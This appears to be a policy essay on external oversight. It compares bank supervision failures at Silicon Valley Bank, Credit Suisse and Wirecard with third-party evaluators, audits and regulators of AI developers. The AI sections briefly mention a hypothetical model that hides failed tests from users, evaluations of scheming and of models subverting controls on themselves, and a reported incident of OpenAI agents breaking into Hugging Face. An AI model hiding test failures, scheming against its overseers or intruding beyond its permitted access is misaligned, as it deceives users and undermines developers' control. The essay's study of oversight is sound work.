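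A supervisor with enough banks could test directly whether closer ties with auditors bring better information without loss of independence. Suppose it oversees 80 medium-sized banks and picks 40 at random for regular early meetings with their internal and external auditors. A separate team, which attends none of the meetings, then examines a sample of bond prices and controls at all 80. If the supervisor already knew about 60% of the team's findings at the banks with meetings and 40% at the others, the meetings brought better information. If its ratings were also more favourable than the team's at the banks with meetings, and only there, the meetings reduced its independence. There are too few of the largest banks, which matter most, for such a test.

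A supervisor could get some evidence more easily, and for large banks too, by looking up three dates for each serious fault: the day an auditor first recorded it, the day the supervisor heard of it and the day the supervisor ordered the bank to correct it. Arndorfer and Minto's argument implies that closer ties shorten the time between the auditor recording a fault and the supervisor hearing of it. If the critics are right, the time between the supervisor hearing of a fault and ordering its correction will grow, because supervisors will give auditors and managers they know a little more time.

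## Whether outside checks led to action before banks failed

Even if auditors and supervisors share everything they know, someone still has to act on it. Arndorfer and Minto treat missing information as the main fault in the three lines, but the UBS and Société Générale cases only partly support this. Three later collapses are a better test, because external auditors and public authorities were already watching the companies, and officials later examined what they had done. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020, and Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023.

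An outside body may fail to prevent a bank's collapse because it did not know about the danger, because it knew and could have acted but held back, or because it wanted to act but had no legal power to do so. More contact between auditors and supervisors would mainly help with the first problem. It therefore matters in each case whether the outsiders knew, whether they told one another and whether they acted.

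### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. Most of these deposits were uninsured, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their cash. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

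The Federal Reserve (2023), the US central bank and the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work seven weeks later. In a covering letter, Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, wrote that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". The reviewers had not supervised the bank, and they had full access to the records. But they acknowledged in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that they wrote quickly and with the benefit of hindsight.

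Supervisors had known about many of the problems for more than a year.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | The bank kept breaching its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk | Raised concerns only as written advice or in conversation |
| November 2021 | Its stress tests and emergency funding plans were weak | Issued six formal findings, but left its liquidity rating at "strong" until the following August |
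| May 2022 | Its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all inadequate | Issued three findings that required immediate attention |
| August 2022 | These weaknesses remained | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and announced an enforcement action |
| Late August 2022 | It was about $18 billion short of the cash it would need in a 30-day crisis | Called the shortfall "operational" and issued no order |
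| November 2022 | Its model had predicted rising interest income, but income was falling | Issued one formal finding and planned another downgrade |
| February 2023 | Large bond losses threatened some banks, with this one as an example | Briefed the Federal Reserve's governors and planned staff training and talks to the industry |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank had failed | Still had the enforcement action in draft |

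The $18 billion shortfall is the clearest example of supervisors knowing about a problem without acting on it. A bank of this size had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, as measured by its own test. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concluded that the bank had apparently broken this rule and that supervisors should have told it to raise more cash at once. In October the bank instead changed the test's assumptions, which cut the amount it supposedly needed by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to look into it in 2023.

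The bank treated interest-rate risk in the same way. In April 2022 it assumed that depositors would leave their money for longer, which made its long-term risk look smaller without changing what it owned. It had told supervisors in January that it was considering this change, and they recorded no concern. The supervisors had also put off a full examination of the bank's interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

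Staff told the reviewers that they had waited partly because they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one. The team that took over in 2021 was also reluctant to overturn a satisfactory rating that its predecessors had given only a few months earlier. The enforcement action had to pass through the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, supervisory and legal staff in Washington and California's regulator. According to the Federal Reserve, work on it slowed further while these parties considered whether to add results from upcoming examinations.

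The review also blames looser rules and a less assertive policy from 2018 onwards. This change came under Barr's predecessor, so Barr had some reason to favour that explanation. But in 2022 supervisors still had the power to ask for an enforcement action limiting the bank's risk-taking while it repaired its controls, or to cite it for having no chief risk officer. They decided against the citation because the bank was looking to fill the post.

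Supervisors did lack some important information. Their standard measures treated the bank's deposits as stable, and supervisors did not foresee how quickly customers could withdraw their money. When the bank was smaller, one examiner reviewed its interest-rate risk and investments, and sometimes its liquidity, in two to three weeks. The Federal Reserve also found that scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, even as the bank grew rapidly.

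Some of the information was in the wrong part of the Federal Reserve. In June 2022 its analysts listed the bank among those with the largest unrealised bond losses relative to capital. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* says the reviewers could not tell whether this work had influenced the bank's supervisors. Arndorfer and Minto's triangle would not have fixed this, because the Federal Reserve, as the bank's supervisor, already had the list.

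A critic of the Federal Reserve argued instead, in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), that supervisors were assertive enough but concentrated on procedures, governance and minor risks rather than the ones that caused the bank to fail. The list of 31 open findings gives this some support, since only seven concerned liquidity or interest-rate risk, while 13 concerned computer systems and data. But according to both the testimony and the Federal Reserve's review, supervisors did not enforce the liquidity rules against breaches they knew about.

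### An auditor who had heard the warnings

KPMG had been the bank's external auditor for 28 years. On 24 February 2023, 14 days before the bank failed, KPMG gave an unqualified opinion on the bank's accounts. It also stated that the bank had effective internal control over financial reporting.

*This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a quarterly meeting in April 2022 at which Federal Reserve supervisors told KPMG about "foundational weaknesses" in the bank's internal audit. They raised the subject again in January 2023. KPMG replied that it had not relied on information from internal audit for more than three years, and it decided that the weaknesses had no implications for its own audit.

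This exchange is close to what Arndorfer and Minto recommend, but it did not change the auditor's opinion. An earlier exchange might still have helped the supervisor. If KPMG had explained in 2020 that it was no longer using internal audit's work, supervisors would have had a reason to examine the department then. They did not issue their finding on it until May 2022.

KPMG's lead audit partner told the subcommittee that judging a client's "risky or even reckless business strategy" was not the firm's responsibility. An audit opinion is not a prediction of whether a business will survive a bank run. Accounting rules also let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them to maturity, so large losses on them need not reduce its reported profit. Silicon Valley Bank could lawfully do this with much of its portfolio, although the trader in the earlier example was wrong to keep his bond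 at the price he paid.

Auditors have to consider whether a client can stay in business. The subcommittee's staff found that KPMG left at least six known risks out of this assessment, which it completed the day before it finished the audit. The staff took no position on whether KPMG had broken auditing standards. Fox Business' *Auditors didn't flag risks building up in banks* reported that KPMG singled out only losses on loans as especially difficult to audit, not losses on bonds or the danger of withdrawals.

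Readers of the accounts also lost a useful warning. For ten years the bank had published an estimate of how a change in interest rates would affect its long-term value. It left the figure out of its last annual report without explanation, according to Bloomberg Tax. Publishing it had been voluntary, so the omission did not necessarily make the accounts wrong. A supervisor who knew about the repeated breaches could have asked KPMG what it thought of the change before the audit ended, which might have helped investors.

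### Credit Suisse and the limits of a supervisor's powers

Credit Suisse was one of Switzerland's two largest banks until the government arranged its takeover by UBS. According to the Swiss supervisor's December 2023 report on the crisis (FINMA, 2023), years of scandals and poor management had cost the bank the trust of customers and investors, and heavy withdrawals left it at risk of immediate insolvency in mid-March 2023.

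FINMA knew Credit Suisse had serious faults. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank and recorded 382 points that required action. From 2012 until the rescue it also opened 43 preliminary investigations, issued nine reprimands and brought 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank, according to Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*.

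A lack of contact with auditors is also an unlikely explanation, because FINMA already relied on audit firms for much of its on-site work. The firms may have missed problems or softened their reports, but FINMA did not need a new line of defence to get information from them.

So FINMA knew about the problems at Credit Suisse and, unlike the Federal Reserve, repeatedly took formal action. It says it intervened early and firmly, but that the bank's managers often resisted its instructions (The Swiss Times, *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management*, 2023). It also says it used its legal powers to the limit, and it has asked for new ones, including the power to impose fines, according to Swissinfo. If that is right, the main failure was that FINMA lacked the legal powers it needed.

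FINMA has an interest in this explanation, because a supervisor that lacked power is less to blame. The number of proceedings indicates how active FINMA was, but not whether it demanded the right changes. A bank that needed 11 enforcement proceedings in about a decade evidently learned little from the early ones, and FINMA might have concluded sooner that more proceedings would not work.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed Credit Suisse's managers for the bank's collapse but concluded that the authorities should have been more alert to the danger, writes Wenger (2025) in *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*. Only months before the rescue, FINMA had also given the bank full marks for its resolution planning (its preparations for being wound up or restructured in a crisis), according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says*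 (2023). Those marks are hard to reconcile with the state having to force a merger over a weekend, even though a good plan for a crisis does not make one less likely.

### Wirecard and the warnings in the newspapers

Wirecard claimed to hold €1.9 billion in accounts managed by outside trustees. On 22 June 2020 it announced that the money was missing. Journalists had been questioning its business for years.

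Two German bodies were responsible for checking that listed companies reported their finances properly. FREP, a privately run panel, examined company accounts first. BaFin, the public financial supervisor, could ask FREP to open an examination and could take one over in certain circumstances. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's securities regulators, reviewed how both bodies had performed but did not investigate the audits themselves.

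ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) reports that FREP made little use of the warnings it had about Wirecard. When whistleblowers and journalists made allegations during its examination of the company's 2014 accounts, FREP did not investigate them thoroughly enough. It did not examine the 2015, 2016 and 2017 accounts in the years when it would normally have selected them, and BaFin did not ask it to. Early in 2019, when another examination was already under way, the press questioned whether much of the revenue Wirecard reported from partner companies existed. FREP and BaFin did not extend the examination to this business until October.

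BaFin and FREP also communicated badly. Confidentiality rules sometimes stopped them from exchanging information. BaFin did not ask for enough detail about FREP's examinations, and FREP did not supply it, so BaFin could not judge whether to take over. Within BaFin, the team responsible for company accounts missed important press articles, including some followed by a sharp fall in Wirecard's share price. The team also learned of some complaints too late.

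Of the three cases, Wirecard gives Arndorfer and Minto the most support. If the people who received the complaints, watched the share price and examined the accounts had met every month, they would have found it harder to treat each warning as a one-off. Yet newspapers had published the most serious allegations, so these people did not need permission to see them. FREP also underestimated the significance of what it knew.

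BaFin also had limited power. It could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but it needed details of that work to form such doubts. BaFin and FREP believed they needed strong evidence to alert the public prosecutor, and ESMA thought the two bodies might lack the powers to obtain that evidence from auditors and others.

Supervision also had gaps in coverage. BaFin supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary as a bank but treated the parent company as a technology business. A bank examiner could therefore find the subsidiary in good order and have no mandate to check whether the parent's revenue was real. Arndorfer and Minto designed their model for banks and insurers, so it would have covered the subsidiary but probably not the parent, which collapsed.

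The external auditor, EY, approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade before it refused to sign those for 2019. These clean opinions probably made the press allegations easier to dismiss. Auditors and supervisors in a fourth line would therefore need to exchange evidence as well as conclusions. For example, BaFin could have asked EY whether it had confirmed the €1.9 billion directly with the banks that supposedly held it.

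### Three different failures

| Company | Information that outsiders lacked | Action they could have taken | Power they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | How fast depositors might leave | Ordering the bank to cover its cash shortfall | Some stricter rules did not yet apply, but supervisors already had strong powers |
| Credit Suisse | Possibly how close the bank was to a crisis | Disputed: FINMA says it did all it could | The power to impose fines |
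| Wirecard | Whether the money and much of the revenue existed | Examining the 2015–2017 accounts after the press reports | An easy way for BaFin to take over, and a mandate to supervise the parent as a bank |

The distinction between will and power is not always clear. A supervisor that expects its superiors or a court to overrule it may stop asking for orders. In 2021, Federal Reserve staff told Silicon Valley Bank to expect an enforcement action over its computer systems. They had the formal power to pursue it, but dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

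Better information can also make supervisors more willing to act. If KPMG had told supervisors that it shared their concern about the cash shortfall, they might have felt more confident about issuing an order. But the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that involving more parties could delay action. Its supervisors already sought agreement from several offices and kept waiting for more evidence. They could have taken even longer if they had also felt obliged to agree on a response with the external auditor and internal audit.

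### Banks that did not fail

Official reviews of bank failures give a biased picture of supervision. Suppose supervisors find dangerous weaknesses at 100 banks. They force 90 to fix them, and all 90 survive. They hesitate at the other ten, and five of those fail. Anyone who read only the five official reviews would conclude that supervisors never act in time, although they did so in nine cases out of ten.

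Open supervisory findings are also less alarming than they look after a collapse. Banks similar to Silicon Valley Bank typically had about ten and did not fail, while Silicon Valley Bank had about three times as many. To learn whether supervision works, researchers need to compare banks that get more of it with similar banks that get less.

Supervisors spend the most time on banks that are large, complex or risky, so simply comparing banks that receive more and less supervision could make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division of the United States into 12 districts. Federal Reserve supervisors record more hours at the largest banks in each district, even after allowing for the banks' size, complexity and risk.

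A bank's rank therefore depends partly on the other banks in its district. For example, a $40 billion bank might be the biggest in one district, while a similar bank elsewhere is the tenth biggest. The first would get more attention for a reason that has little to do with its safety. Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts and compared how they performed.

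The banks that got more attention made less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. However, in a 2016 summary, Hirtle and colleagues reported that these banks' shares were less risky but had correspondingly lower returns.

This is much better evidence than a handful of collapses, but it has limits. A district's biggest bank may differ from its match in hard-to-measure ways, such as how much its managers care about their local reputation. All the banks had a supervisor, so the study compares more supervision with less, not with none. The three researchers also worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks. They measured supervisors' hours, which cover both finding problems and getting them fixed, so the results do not show which of these made banks safer.

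Research on enforcement comes closer to that question. A study by Delis and colleagues found that banks reduced their risk after public enforcement actions such as cease-and-desist orders, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. The finding suggests that firm action matters but is not conclusive. A bank usually receives a public order because it is in trouble, and its owners and lenders may be demanding the same changes.

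On this evidence, supervisors probably make banks safer on average, and their failures in 2020 and 2023 are a poor reason to dismiss them. But the evidence does not show that they would do better with more information from auditors.

### A deadline for acting

At Silicon Valley Bank, a rule about what supervisors must do with a finding would probably have helped more than another meeting. For example, if a bank had not fixed a serious fault within six months, the rule could require its supervisor to either issue a binding order or explain in writing to a senior official why it had not issued one. The supervisor would then have had to make that decision in May 2022 for the six liquidity findings of November 2021. At that time the bank was still removing its hedges against rising interest rates, and it removed the last of them in July.

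An order in May 2022 would not necessarily have saved the bank, since its bonds had already begun to lose value. But it would have given the bank ten months to raise money in relative calm, instead of two days. A public order might have frightened depositors, but supervisors could have kept it confidential, as they intended to do with their draft.

A deadline might lead examiners to record fewer faults, or describe them as minor, to avoid triggering it. The Federal Reserve also warned that more forceful oversight could burden banks and hinder lending. A deadline should therefore apply only to faults that threaten a bank's survival. At Silicon Valley Bank, it would have covered the cash shortfall but not most of the 13 findings on computers and data.

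A deadline would have helped much less at Credit Suisse, where FINMA was already taking formal action, or at Wirecard, where the authorities had not yet established what was wrong. FINMA's experience suggests that supervisors need stronger penalties and should perhaps decide sooner to replace managers who resist instructions. Germany needed a supervisor with authority over the whole company and an easier way to take over a weak examination. It also needed the exchange of information that Arndorfer and Minto recommend, including between teams in the same building.

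## The outside bodies that now check AI developers

A company in the United States or Europe does not need a licence to build an advanced AI model, and no examiner routinely visits it. Most outside checks come from third-party evaluators, organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. Illinois and California have written rules for people who audit AI companies, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

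Suppose a developer trains a model to write software, and the model learns to hide failed tests from its users. An evaluator with access only to the finished model would have to observe it hiding a failed test. An evaluator who could also read the training records might find out when the behaviour began and what had rewarded it. An auditor would more likely ask whether the developer had run the checks promised in its safety policy, and a regulator might order the developer to fix the fault.

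### Evaluators that test models

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that mainly measures what AI models can do without human help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's evaluations, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR did most of them in partnership with the developers, but it tested several Chinese models without their developers' involvement.

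Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo's July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in development.

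The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot block a release or make a developer hand over a model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the UK institute, METR and Apollo among the bodies it had worked with. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as near-final versions.

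In tests like these, the developer decides who gets the model and when, but the evaluators have more freedom in how they test it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the work as open-ended, with outside teams using their own techniques to reach a conclusion about a particular danger. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", for example in the system card, a document that a developer publishes about a new model.

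METR has also reviewed whole companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while it works through a problem), and explained how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies had to approve any non-public information in the public report.

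METR does not accept payment for evaluations or risk assessments, but it does accept free model access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Unlike a bank's external auditor, METR has no fee to lose, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to do its work.

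In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The arrangements that developers announced in autumn 2026 give METR a larger role.

### The pledge to let evaluators inside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every leading AI company to host embedded evaluators, who are third-party evaluators with continuing access inside the company, not only access to a finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" and three tasks: to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to help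 assess the alignment of models (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and of the processes that train them.

Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority. A resident bank examiner answers to a public body, and the bank cannot remove her. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had over it.

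Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged on 12 September to do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The two companies have since carried out their pledges quite differently.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company uses outsiders because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of that material could help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can see the confidential material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

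Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

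METR does not need permission to publish its conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions, which it described in October as narrowly defined. METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November and looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

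Readers of a bank's accounts are in a similar position, because the external auditor publishes an opinion but keeps its working papers private. But audit regulators can inspect those papers, and nobody does the same on behalf of METR's readers. The table of missing evidence is therefore more useful to METR's readers than it would be in an audit report.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.

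Evaluators' funding also varies. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work but has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Banks face the same issue when their audit firm also wants to sell them consulting.

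### Four sets of terms at OpenAI

OpenAI signed its agreements a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Each has its own task and terms.

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
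- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and alerts from the monitoring systems. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR test those systems again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly).
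- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

Transluce has given the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends it devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. From early December they are to have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and they can ask for more. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

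Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. If Transluce found that an internal-only model hid failed tests, it could tell the committee but not the public. A bank's audit committee similarly learns things that shareholders do not.

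Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

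UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data just because they are unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

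These terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Mother Jones in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its first assessment would be less expansive than METR's proposal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

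OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details.

### An annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, which, unlike the pledges, makes an outside check compulsory. From 1 January 2028, a "large frontier developer" must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The Act applies that term to a developer of the most advanced models that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous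 year.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as a bank does. The auditor must have no other financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. An auditor that hopes to be hired again the next year still has a reason to please the developer.

The Act requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to LegiScan's summary of the enrolled version, *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover the assessment and reduction of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. In the example of the model that hides failed tests, the auditor would check whether the developer had done the testing its framework required, but would not necessarily test the model itself.

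The developer must give the auditor access to the material reasonably needed for the audit. It publishes a redacted version of the report, sends copies to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general, and keeps the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026).

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Didech, a legislator quoted by Capitol News Illinois, expects both small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms to be able to do the audits. The accounting firms know how to run an independent audit, while the specialists are more likely to know how a model might deceive its testers.

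### Certified assessors in California

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on those who check AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which will assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify them. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and requires standards of independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

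The nearest counterpart in banking is therefore the audit regulator. If certification works well, it could give outsiders some reason to trust an assessor whose evidence they cannot see. But a certificate would not oblige a developer to let the assessor in, so the effect also depends on other laws or on what the developer agrees to.

### The White House accord

Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC story in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The story adds that the participants had not settled who would fund the auditors or evaluators, how much access they would get or who they would report to.

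The word "or" gives companies a wide choice. A company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who checks whether it follows its own procedures, or with an evaluator who tests one model for one danger. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well meet those commitments, but not Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

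An AI company that dropped its evaluator would break its commitment under the accord, but not the law. A bank has less freedom over its external audit, because the law requires one and accounting and auditing standards define most of the work.

### Regulators in Brussels and New York

The European Commission's powers come closest to a bank supervisor's. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots). If these are not enough to determine whether a company complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code.

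The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. In Illinois, the highest penalty for a single violation is $3 million, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that size.

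Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to bring in qualified independent evaluators. A developer may do without them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The developer chooses the evaluators. The code calls for them to have appropriate access, which could mean anything from prompting a finished model to inspecting its internal workings.

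New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The Act places a new AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners know how to inspect companies that are reluctant to disclose information, but few are likely to know how to test a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

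### The nearest counterparts in banking

| Body | Nearest banking counterpart | Access | Duty | Payment | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Resident examiner, for access only | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, with some exclusions | To assess risks and publish its conclusions | No fee | None |
| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | None; an outside specialist on a single review is the closest | Models, records and staff that OpenAI approves | To answer agreed questions and publish a report | Transluce takes no fee | None |
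| UK AI Security Institute | None | Whatever developers agree to share | To inform the government about AI risks | Public funds | None |
| Auditor under the Illinois Act | External auditor | Material that the audit reasonably needs | To report on compliance with the Act | The developer, whatever the result | A legal right to material; only the attorney general can seek penalties |
| Auditor or evaluator under the accord | External auditor, without the legal duty to have one | Left to the company | Left to the company | Unsettled | None |
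| European Commission | Supervisor | Documents, models and source code | To enforce the AI Act | Public funds | Corrections, market withdrawal and fines |
| New York's AI office | Supervisor, with narrower powers | Safety frameworks and incident reports | To oversee large developers | State agency | The attorney general can seek penalties |

The UK AI Security Institute has no real counterpart in banking, where a state body that examines banks normally has powers over them. If the institute's researchers find a dangerous fault, they can tell the developer and the government, but the developer decides what to do unless some other law applies.

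METR, Apollo and Transluce also try to find out whether a product is dangerous to the public, a job that banking leaves mostly to supervisors and the bank's own staff. They choose many of their own methods, and no law requires a developer to hire them in particular. If one of them leaves over a dispute about access, the developer can carry on without a replacement, whereas a listed bank must replace an external auditor that resigns.

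Even the Commission has no equivalent of a bank supervisor's power to withdraw a licence. It can take a model off the EU market, but an American developer could continue to train the model and use it internally. Apollo and METR are now looking for some of the risks in this kind of internal use.

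## Whether those bodies could serve as a fourth line for AI developers

Outsiders can hardly be a fourth line in Arndorfer and Minto's 2015 sense unless the AI developer has the other three. Their triangle includes an internal auditor, who in a bank can show outsiders where controls are weak and follow up on the outsiders' findings after they leave. If an AI developer has no internal auditor, an evaluator has to deal with the people who built the model or the managers who want to release it.

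### The inner lines at AI developers

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could divide these duties. Research leads and product managers would form the first line, and the risk, legal and compliance teams the second. Internal audit would be the third line and report to the board. It could check the other two lines itself, commission an external audit, or bring in a red team (people who try to make a model misbehave).

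In this design, outsiders work for the third line, which chooses them and decides what they look at. Arndorfer and Minto instead make outsiders a separate fourth line. Schuett knew of their proposal but cited the objection that more lines would over-complicate the model. He also acknowledged that no good study had shown that even three lines reduce risk.

In 2022 the big technology companies, such as Google and Microsoft, all seemed to have internal audit units, though these often neglected the risks that AI poses to society. Smaller research labs, among which Schuett included OpenAI, usually had none. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that developers should create one but warned that senior managers could capture it.

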